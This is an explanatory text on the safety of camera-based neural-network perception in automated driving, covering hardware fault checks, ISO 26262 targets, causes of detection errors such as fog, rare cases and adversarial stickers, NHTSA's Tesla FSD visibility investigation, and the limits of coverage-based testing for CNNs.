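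Geissler and colleagues repeated the experiment with images from traffic cameras, where some errors are more dangerous than others. The most common dangerous error caused by flips in weights was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and setting out-of-range values to zero prevented more than 99% of these cases. The team used only images that the network classified correctly without a fault, so the result shows how well the check protects correct answers. The check can't detect a pedestrian whom a network without a fault misses while all its values are in the normal range.

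Engineers can also derive a limit for a single filter from its arithmetic, without recording any values. They choose a reference input x⁰ for which they know the correct output f(x⁰). For any other input x, the output must satisfy

|f(x) − f(x⁰)| ≤ Q × Σ|xᵢ − xᵢ⁰|

where Q is the filter's largest weight, ignoring its sign. Take the 3×3 edge filter from the earlier example, without its bias. Its largest weight is 1, and on a patch where every pixel is 100 its output is 0. At the edge of the pedestrian's coat, six pixels are 200 and three are 40, so the sum of the differences is 6 × 100 + 3 × 60 = 780. The correct output is 480. If a fault changes it to 5,000, the check fails and the computer detects the fault, but a change to 600 passes.

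This check works much better with integers than with floating-point numbers. A 16-bit integer can take 65,536 values, and only 1,561 of them lie between −780 and 780, so the check would catch about 98% of wrong values. Floating-point numbers are concentrated around zero, and more than half of all 32-bit values lie between those limits, so the check would catch fewer than half of wrong values, though many of those it missed would be too small to matter.

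Chip designers can also protect the memory directly. Error-correcting codes store extra bits that let the hardware restore a single flipped bit. Geissler and colleagues note that these codes usually can't correct several flips at once, and that they need more space and computation, so designers typically protect only critical parts of the memory.

### The hardware target for ASIL D

ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for how often random hardware faults may violate a safety goal. At ASIL D, the target is at most 10 FIT, according to a table published by the chip maker Texas Instruments (2020). One FIT ("failure in time") is one failure per billion hours, so the limit is one violation per 100 million hours. For a million cars each driven 400 hours a year, that is four violations a year in total. The chip maker Infineon notes that the standard also permits an alternative to calculating the violation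 rate.

The table also contains two hardware design targets. Roughly, at least 99% of the relevant failure rate must come from faults that are harmless on their own or covered by a safety mechanism. The corresponding target for faults that could stay hidden until a second fault occurs is 90%.

Fault-injection results help engineers to estimate whether a design meets the 10 FIT limit:

violation rate = fault rate × share of faults that cause harm × share that the safety mechanisms miss

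Suppose bit flips occur at a rate of 1,000 FIT in the memory that holds a network's weights, and 2% of them would lead to a dangerous error. Without protection, the rate of dangerous errors is 20 FIT, twice the limit for all the hardware involved. If range supervision catches 99% of the dangerous flips, the rate falls to 0.2 FIT. The fault rate is invented, and a real analysis would have to consider how an error in one image affects the driving.

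Engineers have long made calculations like this for other electronics, and established methods largely cover a network's repeatability, timing and hardware faults. Timing on chips with shared memory is the least settled part, because tests can miss the worst case and manufacturers don't always publish the details needed to calculate it. For example, Shanmugavelu and colleagues could not fully explain the variation they measured on NVIDIA's GPUs because the GPUs' scheduling method is proprietary.

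The 10 FIT limit applies only to random hardware faults. Suppose a network on healthy hardware misses a pedestrian once every 1,000 hours because its training images included too few people in dark clothing. If each miss violates the safety goal, the rate is 100,000 times the limit, but these misses don't count in the hardware calculation because no component has failed.

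## Why a network without faults still gives wrong answers

A network can miss a pedestrian in dark clothing even when the memory, processor and timing work correctly. ISO 21448 describes such a failure as a chain of cause and effect. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) applies that chain to neural networks, using the example of a road sign that means "stop" but looks unlike any sign in the training images. The gap in the training is the source of the functional insufficiency, and the unfamiliar sign is the triggering condition. The network then fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive on. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also means "stop", the car still stops and no harm follows.

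A network could miss a stop sign because the sign looks unfamiliar, but it could also miss an ordinary one because of fog, a sticker or errors in the training labels. More training images might help with the unfamiliar sign but do little about the sticker, so engineers need to know the cause before they can choose a remedy.

### Rare people and objects

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair. A detector that finds everyone on foot and misses every wheelchair user has a recall of 99.9%, and its misses hardly affect the loss. Developers can give such cases more weight or show them more often during training, but Abrecht and colleagues warn that this may affect how well the network handles other cases.

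There are also many kinds of rare cases, such as a person crawling, a horse on a motorway or two people carrying a mattress. If there are 10,000 kinds and each occurs once in ten million kilometres, a car encounters one of them every 1,000 kilometres on average. A million kilometres of recordings would contain only about a tenth of the kinds, most of them just once.

Children are a more ordinary example. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in 8,311 street images from public datasets by gender, age group and, where they could, skin tone, then ran eight pedestrian detectors on the images. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. At night, it also differed significantly between men and women.

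Children appear less often than adults in most street recordings, which may explain part of the gap. They are also smaller, so the detector has fewer pixels to use. In the earlier camera example, the child would appear only 38 pixels tall at 30 metres, compared with 57 for the adult. The researchers tested the detectors on stored images of real streets, one at a time. A car that also tracks objects or has lidar might have noticed some of the children its camera detector missed.

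### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a network was trained on and the data it meets in use. Weather is the most familiar cause. The edge filter from the earlier example responded to a bright wall (200) next to a dark coat (40) with 480, or 380 after the bias of −100. Now let fog block 80% of the light from the scene and replace it with an even grey of 180:

wall: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 180 = 184

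coat: 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 180 = 152

The filter now gives 3 × (184 − 152) = 96. Adding the bias gives −4, which the activation function turns into 0, so later layers receive no sign of this edge. The image still contains a difference of 32 brightness levels, and a filter trained on foggy images might have used it.

In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019) measured how much this kind of change matters. They took standard detectors trained on clean images and tested them on copies with 15 types of artificial damage, including fog, snow, blur and sensor noise, each at five strengths. Depending on the detector and dataset, average precision fell to between 30% and 60% of its original value. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes mostly from German cities, the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN dropped from 36.4 to an average of 12.2.

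Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of various artworks raised the detector's score on damaged images to 17.2, still less than half its normal score, with almost no loss on clean images. The repainting changes textures but leaves shapes recognisable, so the network presumably learned to rely more on shape. These are laboratory results, and the averages include much heavier damage than a car would meet on most days, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car would miss someone in real fog.

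Abrecht and colleagues distinguish shift over time from what they call domain mismatch. Shift over time occurs as seasons and fashions change, sensors age, and new kinds of vehicle appear. When electric scooters arrived, many datasets did not contain them, and a detector would generally have labelled the rider a pedestrian. A program using that label might predict that the rider would travel 2.8 metres in two seconds, but a scooter at 20 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

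Domain mismatch comes from how developers obtain their data. They may record with one camera and install another in the car, train on computer-generated scenes, or collect images in one country and sell the car in another. If the test images have the same mismatch as the training images, the network can pass its tests and still do badly on the road.

### Background cues

Most pedestrians in street recordings are upright and on a pavement or crossing, so a network can reduce its training error partly by responding to kerbs and crossing stripes. This is often useful, since a blurred upright shape on a crossing is probably a person. It becomes dangerous when someone walks along a motorway after a breakdown, because the usual surroundings are missing.

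Abrecht and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers pasted a guitar onto a picture of a monkey and the network then detected a person, presumably because guitars in its training images usually appeared with people. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) measured this effect on a larger scale by cutting objects out of photographs and pasting them onto other backgrounds. With the most misleading background for each object, networks misclassified up to about 88% of the images, even though they could classify the objects correctly.

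The photographs showed animals, vehicles and everyday objects against backgrounds chosen to cause the most errors, so there is no reason to expect a similar figure in street traffic. But the mechanism is the same causal confusion already seen in driving networks.

### Missing and wrong labels

People draw most of the boxes a detector learns from, and they sometimes miss a pedestrian. Training then treats that part of the image as background, which makes the network less likely to detect similar people. Random errors largely average out, and Abrecht and colleagues note that a small amount of label noise may even help a network generalise. Systematic errors are worse. Because labellers tend to miss the people who are hardest to see, the network learns to miss them too.

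The same labelling error in the test data hides the detector's failure. Suppose a set of test images contains 1,000 pedestrians and the labellers missed 50 of them, all in dark clothing. The detector finds 900 of the 950 labelled pedestrians and none of the other 50. Its measured recall is 900/950, or about 95%, but its true recall is 900/1,000, or 90%.

Dwyer (2020), a founder of the image-software company Roboflow, checked a widely used set of 15,000 driving images by hand. In *A Popular Self-Driving Car Dataset Is Missing Labels for Hundreds of Pedestrians*, he reported problems with 4,986 of them, or a third. Roboflow had an interest in the finding because it sells tools for managing such data, but the images are public, so anyone could check the result. The set came from an open-source teaching project, and carmakers may well label their own data more carefully.

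### Small changes to the input

A network's output can also change a great deal when the image hardly changes at all. Take a unit with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If random noise raises or lowers every input by 1, most of the effects cancel out, and the unit's sum typically moves by about 1. But if every input with a positive weight goes up by 1 and every input with a negative weight goes down by 1, the sum moves by

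10,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 100

No single input has changed by more than one brightness level out of 255, which a person could not see.

Someone who knows the weights can calculate such a change for a whole network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) did so in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their network classified a photograph as a panda with a score of 57.7%. After an invisible change, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with a score of 99.3%. The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed on purpose to cause an error.

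Rain and sensor noise do not line up with a network's weights in this way, so an adversarial example shows how bad the worst case is but is little evidence about an average drive. Milder instability does occur in ordinary video. Abrecht and colleagues describe objects that a detector finds in some images of a short sequence and misses in others, although the scene has barely changed. These misses matter for a tracker that waits for three detections in a row. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 80% of images, independently each time, it finds the pedestrian in all of the first three images only 51% of the time.

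Researchers have also tried to prove that no change below a stated size can alter a network's answer, a subject for a later section.

### Stickers on road signs

An attacker cannot normally edit the pixels inside a car's computer but can alter a road sign. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) stuck black and white strips onto a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their network classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames. The team had trained this network for research, and no car acted on its output.

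Seven years later, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks of this type on the sign recognition systems of commercially available cars. Some attacks worked every time against certain functions, but overall the attacks succeeded much less often than the earlier experiments on research networks had suggested.

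One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly store a sign's position once they have detected it. To hide a stop sign, an attacker therefore has to fool the network in every image as the car approaches. If a sticker hides the sign in 95% of images, independently of one another, the chance that the sign stays hidden through 30 images is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. The same design helps an attacker who wants to plant a false sign, because one detection can be enough.

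So attacks that often succeed against research networks succeed less often against cars, but some still work. In this case, ordinary software around the network accounted for the difference.

### Confidence and calibration

All these errors would be easier to manage if the network gave a low score whenever it was likely to be wrong. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right:

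P(detection is correct | score = p) = p

Of 100 detections with a score of 0.9, about 90 should be correct. If only 70 are, the detector is overconfident, and a planner that treats the score as the probability of a correct detection allows for 10 false detections when there are 30.

To describe calibration in one number, engineers sort detections into groups by score, take the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. They call the result the expected calibration error. With a second, invented group, the calculation looks like this:

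| Score | Detections | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 55 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error is ½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.05 = 0.125.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found a calibration error of 16.5% for a 110-layer CNN that sorted small photographs into 100 classes. They reduced it to 1.3% by dividing the network's raw outputs by a constant T before converting them into scores. With two classes, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a raw output of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Dividing this by T = 2.6 gives 0.85, which converts to a score of 0.70, the detector's real accuracy in the example.

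The correction has limits. Developers choose T using data recorded under certain conditions, and Abrecht and colleagues point out that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. A network whose scores are well calibrated in sunshine may be overconfident in fog, where accurate scores matter most to the planner. Dividing by T also doesn't make the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If 70% of all detections are correct and every one has a score of 0.70, the detector is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for picking out the mistakes. The correction also can't help when the network produces no box for a pedestrian, because there is no score to correct.

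Softmax, the usual way of turning a network's raw outputs into scores, can also give a high score to an object that fits none of the network's classes. Suppose the classes are pedestrian, cyclist, car and background, and the raw outputs for a scooter rider are 4, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax gives "pedestrian" a score of e⁴ / (e⁴ + e + 1 + 1), or 0.92. The network has no class for "something else", so a high score means only that the other listed classes fit less well. A separate monitor can check for unfamiliar inputs, but it has to use something other than this score.

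### Two ways to order the causes

Abrecht and colleagues use the term "safety concern" for a source of functional insufficiencies in a network. They list fourteen, in four groups:

| Group | Concerns include |
|---|---|
| Open world | conditions nobody can specify in full, rare cases missing from the data, change over time |
| Data | overlap between training and test data, poor labels, bias, domain mismatch |
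| Network | side effects of design choices, unreliable confidence, unstable outputs, workings that people cannot follow |
| Evaluation | gaps between what developers want, specify and build; average scores that ignore danger |

Grouping the problems by origin lets a company assign each one to the people who can deal with it. For example, data engineers can look for nearly identical images in the training and test sets, while safety engineers question the choice of score. The concerns about the open world and evaluation apply to any component of an automated car, and only the other two groups are specific to deep learning.

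The scheme covers only perception networks trained on labelled data. Its developers refined it from an earlier list of nine concerns in discussions with safety experts, so it is based on professional experience and published examples rather than counts of failures. A reviewer can use it to check whether a manufacturer has forgotten a cause, but it does not rank the concerns or show how much risk each one adds. One of the listed concerns is that two networks can have the same test score and quite different hidden weaknesses, which would make that risk hard to measure.

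In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) try to grade the risks from five limitations of the network. They assess each limitation with the hazard analysis from ISO 26262 and with a procedure from the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 that rates how much damage an attack would do and how feasible it is.

| Limitation | Hazard | Security risk |
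|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | high |
| Heavy computation | answer arrives too late to brake or steer | low to medium |
| Lack of explainability | developers cannot find a failure mode | medium |
| Implausible outputs | car reacts to something impossible, such as a floating pedestrian | medium |
| Lack of robustness | altered input causes a missed or wrong detection | high |

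Poor generalisation and lack of robustness rank highest. Pavlitska and colleagues also distinguish a network's "nature" from its "nurture". Nurture includes biased data, poor labels and too little training, which developers can often correct. Sensitivity to tiny changes is harder to remove and may be part of the nature of such networks, as the calculation with 10,000 weights suggests.

The ratings rest on the three researchers' own judgement, as they acknowledge, without incident data or a wider panel of experts. Some are hard to compare because they make different assumptions about the driver. The researchers rated implausible outputs C2 for controllability because a driver might regain control, but adversarial inputs C3 because a Level 4 car has no driver to fall back on. For the same driverless car, both would presumably be C3. The hazard analysis does not include a rating for how likely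 a failure is, so a high grade is not evidence that networks often fail in that way.

Both works list unfamiliar conditions among the main problems, which the evidence on shift and rare cases supports. Their grade for adversarial attacks is more doubtful, because the published attacks worked much less often on commercial cars.

### Tesla's software in reduced visibility

Evidence from public roads is harder to interpret than a laboratory result, and the investigation of Tesla by the US regulator, NHTSA, shows why. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone. The company added software, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, that is supposed to detect when the cameras' visibility is poor and warn the driver.

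NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage that can precede a recall. NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes. One of them killed a pedestrian in November 2023, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that the agency was also checking whether six more crashes involved the same problem.

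In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it gave no warning until just before the impact. A warning that late is of little use, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in one second and needs about 55 metres to stop with the firm braking assumed earlier. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

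Tesla started work on an update to the warning system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. The company's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and the agency believes that some may have gone unreported.

The investigation was still open in October 2026 and covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). An open investigation does not establish that the cars have a defect.

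The network's role in the nine crashes is not publicly known. Glare may have washed out the image so completely that no software could have found the road user. The image may instead have held enough information, but the detector missed it, as the edge filter did in fog. Or the car may have detected the poor visibility but warned the driver too late or too faintly. The likely remedy is another sensor in the first case, more training data in the second, and a better alert in the third.

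In *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the size of the datasets behind two versions of the visibility check, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. These datasets include training data, so at least part of the check appears to be learned. If so, it could suffer from the same shortage of rare cases as the detector it is meant to back up.

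NHTSA also asked for the check's threshold and for any changes Tesla had made to reduce false alarms and needless braking, including how those changes affected the number of missed cases. It wanted to know why Tesla had made the alert milder in 2024, changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. The drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to step in.

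Even with complete answers about the nine crashes, NHTSA could calculate a failure rate only if it knew how far the cars had driven on FSD in glare, fog and dust without crashing. It asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but that request did not include a breakdown by visibility.

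## ASIL D software methods applied to a trained network

NHTSA would need a failure rate to judge how well Tesla's software handles glare, but ISO 26262 does not require manufacturers to measure a failure rate for software. Part 6 of the standard lists methods for preventing faults or finding them before release. Salay and Czarnecki count 83 of them in the first edition, from naming conventions to tests of the finished program. For each method, the standard specifies whether it is highly recommended, recommended or given no recommendation at each ASIL.

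A CNN in a car consists of inference code and weights. The inference code is an ordinary program that multiplies, adds and compares numbers, and the weights are a large file of numbers that the program uses. Engineers can apply the Part 6 methods to the inference code as usual, but most of these methods reveal little about the weights, which determine whether the car recognises a pedestrian.

### What the methods find in ordinary code and in a CNN

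Suppose a programmer has written this braking rule for the city car, with distances in metres:

```
if (distance < 21 and approaching) or driver_brakes:
    apply_brakes()
```

Developers must be able to trace every safety requirement to the code that fulfils it, and the code back to a requirement. In a hand-written rule for pedestrians within 21 metres, for example, the 21 comes from the stopping distance at 50 km/h. If the company later allows the car to drive at 60 km/h, which requires about 28 metres, the developers can look up which line to change. In a CNN, they can trace the requirement to report every pedestrian within 21 metres only to the whole file of weights. No particular set of weights is responsible for pedestrians between 21 and 28 metres away, so the developers might have to retrain the network, which could change any of its weights.

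The standard also restricts the size of components and expects each one to do closely related tasks, because people find faults more easily in short pieces of code. Engineers could split a CNN between any two layers, but the feature maps passed between the halves have no written meaning, so neither half would have a requirement that someone could check. Salay and colleagues add that it is hard to judge how complex a learned component is when nobody can see how it works.

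During an inspection, reviewers compare the code line by line with the requirement, so they would notice if the programmer had typed 2.1 instead of 21, or "or" instead of "and". But a reviewer who sees a weight of 0.0173 in a CNN can't tell whether it should have been 0.0713.

Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. They find faults such as division by zero, a variable read before it is set, or code that can never run. In inference code, they might find a loop that reads one pixel beyond the edge of the image. These findings are useful, but they would be the same if the network's weights were random numbers.

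For requirement-based tests, engineers derive inputs and correct outputs from the requirement, especially at its boundaries. They might test the braking rule at 20.9, 21.0 and 21.1 metres. If it also works at 10 metres, they can reasonably assume it works at 15, because the same line of code handles both. They can test a detector with pedestrians at these distances too, but finding a man in a red coat at 15 metres is little evidence that it will find a woman in a grey one.

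Salay and Czarnecki point out that a failed software test is serious at every ASIL and that developers must assess each failure individually. Developers can normally correct the code so that the test passes. The detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 93% on 1,000 pedestrians, would leave them 70 failures to assess, and retraining it to correct some of these could cause others.

### Why "pedestrian" has no complete specification

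Salay and Czarnecki attribute most of these problems to the lack of a complete specification for the task and to weights that people cannot interpret. To show what a specification would involve, they try to define a pedestrian.

An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This is a sufficient condition, but it leaves out a wheelchair user and someone whose head is behind a branch. One necessary condition is that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall, which excludes lamp posts but not litter bins. Engineers can add more conditions of both kinds, but some objects will always meet the necessary conditions without meeting the sufficient ones, and the definition doesn't settle whether those are pedestrians.

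The conditions also contain words such as "leg" and "torso", which would need their own definitions in terms of pixels. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

A good fit to the training images does not verify anything, because training adjusts the weights until the network fits them.

Developers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a stricter requirement. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" has no complete specification, but Salay and Czarnecki think "detect all obstacles within 10 metres" could have one and that programmers could meet it with lidar, radar and conventional signal processing. This requirement would also cover pedestrians. The two researchers propose that developers should have to show that a task needs machine learning before they use it to meet a safety requirement. However, a car that treats everything as an obstacle can't tell which of two unavoidable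 obstacles is a person.

### How many methods remain

To measure the effect of the two obstacles, Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the standard's methods would still be usable. Their score for an ASIL a is

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over all methods m of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if developers can still use the method and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is 2 if the standard highly recommends the method at that ASIL, 1 if it recommends it and 0 if it makes no recommendation.

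Suppose there were only three methods, with inspection and static analysis highly recommended (weight 2 each) and walk-throughs recommended (weight 1). The total weight is 5. If nobody can read the implementation, inspections and walk-throughs are impossible, so only static analysis counts and the score is 2/5 = 0.4.

The published scores are averages over the four ASILs:

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
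|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly vary between ASILs, so they are a fair guide to ASIL D. Testing scores 0.97 with an unreadable implementation because most tests only compare outputs with the specification. But a pedestrian detector has an unreadable implementation and also lacks a complete specification, and the table has no row for that combination. A method that works despite both problems must also work with either one alone, so the scores for the combination can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

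These figures measure how many methods are usable, weighted by how strongly each is recommended. They do not measure how many faults the methods would find, and they depend on the two researchers' judgement of each method.

Salay and colleagues (2017) sorted the 34 methods that apply to individual software units into three categories. Developers can use some, such as boundary-value testing and fault injection, on a learned component without changes. Others, such as walk-throughs, need adapting. About 40% do not apply at all because they concern source code. Most of the highly recommended methods that still apply unchanged belong to the lower ASILs. *Neural Criticality* (Diviš and Hrúz, 2021) appears to reverse the 40% figure, citing Salay and Czarnecki for a claim that only 40% of methods can be transferred to machine learning.

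Some of the methods that no longer apply are unnecessary for a trained network. For example, its weights have no variable names, so it doesn't need the rule against using one name for several purposes. Losing inspections and walk-throughs matters much more, because reviewers use them to check a program's logic directly.

Both analyses used the 2011 first edition of ISO 26262, which covered passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 second edition also covers trucks, buses and motorcycles. Anyone applying the scores to it would need to check them against its revised tables, but the obstacles remain. Diviš and Hrúz note that the 2018 edition still defines no validation process or metrics for models of this kind.

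### Full structural coverage from one image

Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have exercised. It reveals code that the tests never reached, which could contain a fault or do something nobody intended. ISO 26262 lists three measures for software units:

- Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests have run.
- Branch coverage is the share of possible outcomes of each decision, such as braking and not braking, that the tests have produced.
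- Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself while the other conditions stay the same.

Four tests achieve full MC/DC for the braking rule:

| Test | Distance < 21 | Approaching | Driver brakes | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | brake |
| 2 | no | yes | no | don't brake |
| 3 | yes | no | no | don't brake |
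| 4 | yes | no | yes | brake |

Test 1 alone gives full statement coverage, and tests 1 and 2 together give full branch coverage. All four tests together satisfy MC/DC, because tests 1 and 2 differ only in the distance, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the car is approaching, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the driver brakes, and the result changes in each pair. If the programmer had written "or" instead of "and", test 1 would still pass, but tests 2 and 3 would fail.

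At ASIL D, the standard highly recommends branch coverage and MC/DC. Now consider the inference code for a convolutional layer, in simplified form:

```
for every filter and every position:
    sum = bias + weights × pixels
    if sum < 0:
        sum = 0
    store sum
```

When the program applies the same edge filter to the earlier image of a dark coat in front of a bright wall, the sum at the coat's left edge is 480 − 100 = 380, which the program leaves unchanged. At the right edge, the sum is −480 − 100 = −580, which the program replaces with zero. This single image therefore makes the program run every line and take both branches. It also achieves full MC/DC, because the decision has only one condition.

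A picture of an empty road would probably do the same, and so would a network with random weights. Hand-written code usually takes a different branch when it behaves differently, but a CNN runs the same few lines with different numbers whether it finds a pedestrian or misses one.

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) confirmed this on 15 networks, three of them based on NVIDIA's PilotNet architecture. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each network. Code coverage is still useful for the ordinary programs around the network, such as the one that removes duplicate bounding boxes, because they contain decisions that people wrote.

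### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting the network's units instead of its lines of code:

neuron coverage = units with an output above t for at least one test input / all units

In that comparison, they scaled each layer's outputs to between 0 and 1 and set t to 0.75. The ten inputs that had covered all the code covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the units in the three driving networks. This at least shows that most units did not respond strongly to the tests.

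They also built a tool that generates test images. It starts with an ordinary image and changes it, for example by making it darker, until several networks trained for the same task disagree. At least one must then be wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. It also searches for changes that activate units no earlier test has activated. From 2,000 starting images, the tool found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network.

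But it is not clear that neuron coverage helped. In three runs with images of handwritten digits, setting the tool to raise coverage reduced the number of disagreements it found by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues considered this worthwhile because the new images were more varied, and many disagreements may have the same cause. Full coverage also doesn't show that a driving network has been tested thoroughly, because the tool needed only about 12 seconds and 12 starting images to activate every unit of one outside its fully connected layers.

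A coverage measure is useful for safety only if tests with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined whether this holds for neuron coverage in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They modified methods for generating adversarial examples so that the images also increased neuron coverage. Test sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, contained images that looked less natural and produced answers that favoured particular classes. A team aiming for a coverage target could therefore end up with worse tests.

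According to *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), earlier high-coverage testing probably found faults because it searched for adversarial examples, not because of its coverage. A tool that deliberately changes images to make a network fail will find errors whether or not it measures coverage.

Aghababaeyan and colleagues give a more basic reason in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021). Testers of ordinary software assume that a program will behave similarly on inputs that exercise the same part of it, and adversarial examples violate this assumption. They also note that more varied inputs don't necessarily increase neuron coverage.

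Researchers have proposed many other measures since. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists more than a dozen, including some that record how strongly each unit responds or how its output changes over time. One of the leading measures, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how the outputs of a layer vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026), Kim, Humbatova and colleagues showed that NLC lacks two basic properties of a coverage measure: adding a test should never lower the score, and reordering the tests should not change it. A team might therefore improve its score by deleting or reordering tests. They also question how the original study decided which test sets were better, since its favourable results depended on that decision.

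In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki suggested that neuron coverage or a version of MC/DC for networks could serve the purpose of the standard's coverage requirement. Later results make this doubtful for neuron coverage. It can show that some units never responded to any test, but a high score is not good evidence that a detector is safe.

### Open questions in the Swedish vehicle industry

Engineers who have to apply the standard have raised similar doubts. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, report on six workshops with vehicle makers and engineering companies in Sweden, including Volvo Cars and the truck maker Volvo. Much of the discussion used the example of a camera that detects animals on the road. The participants wanted a detector that neither misses an animal nor makes the car brake for one that isn't there, even at dusk, in rain or in sun glare. They could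 not say how to specify an acceptable level of robustness.

They also left several questions about ISO 26262 open:

- Does a network count as a single software unit or as a larger component?
- Can developers treat a misclassification like a hardware failure, with the numerical targets that apply to hardware?
- What would sufficient test coverage mean for a network?
- Which measure of accuracy should the requirements contain?

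Treating misclassifications as hardware failures would give developers a numerical target, the ASIL D limit described earlier of one safety goal violation in 100 million hours. A camera that takes ten images a second records 3.6 trillion images in that time, far more than any labelled test set contains, although not every missed detection violates a safety goal. The comparison also fails because a frozen network's errors are repeatable rather than random.

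At the workshops, the truck makers asked whether they could use images recorded from a car, since a truck's camera is mounted higher. If they can't, they may need a separate set of training images, and safety evidence from the car would not fully apply to the truck.

In 2017, Borg and colleagues also surveyed 49 people who worked on safety-critical systems, 20 of them in the automotive industry. Twenty-nine agreed that their organisations found verifying learned features particularly difficult, and only 10 considered their organisations well prepared. The respondents were volunteers from the project's own network and LinkedIn groups, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey reflects early concerns and can't show how well prepared carmakers are today.

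The team also reviewed 64 research papers and found that none of the proposed solutions addressed how to specify requirements. Yet most of the workshops' questions depend on having those requirements. For example, an engineer can't decide how much testing is sufficient without first deciding what the network must do.

### Partial specifications and data requirements

Even without a complete definition of "pedestrian", engineers can write down some things that must be true. Salay and Czarnecki propose requiring developers to produce the strongest partial specification they can. The height limit is one example. Others could describe context, such as a rule that a human figure in a shop window may be a mannequin.

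A particularly useful kind of partial specification is an invariant, a change to the input that should not change the output:

F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I

Here F is the detector and g is the change, such as adding snow to the image. Engineers can take 1,000 images in which the detector finds a pedestrian, add snow and count how many of the pedestrians it still finds. They need no new labels. If it finds 940, the added snow caused the other 60 detections to fail.

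This test depends on how realistic the artificial snow is. Invariants also cannot show whether the original answer was right. A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every invariant of this kind, so engineers still need labelled images.

Developers can use a partial specification during training by adding a penalty to the loss when the network violates it, as Waymo's researchers did for collisions in *ChauffeurNet*. They can also check the network's outputs against the specification while the car is driving, or try to prove that the trained network always satisfies it.

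For everything that a partial specification does not cover, Salay and Czarnecki want requirements for the data. Engineers divide the possible inputs into categories and specify how many images they need from each. With four light conditions, five kinds of weather, four ranges of distance and six groups of pedestrians, there are

4 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 480

combinations. At 100 images each, the minimum is 48,000, and the engineers can require more for combinations with a higher risk, such as children close to the car at night.

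This restores some traceability. A reviewer can start with the requirement to recognise wheelchair users, find the training and test images that show them, and look up the detector's recall on those images. The reviewer can also see when a category has no images, which the overall recall would not show.

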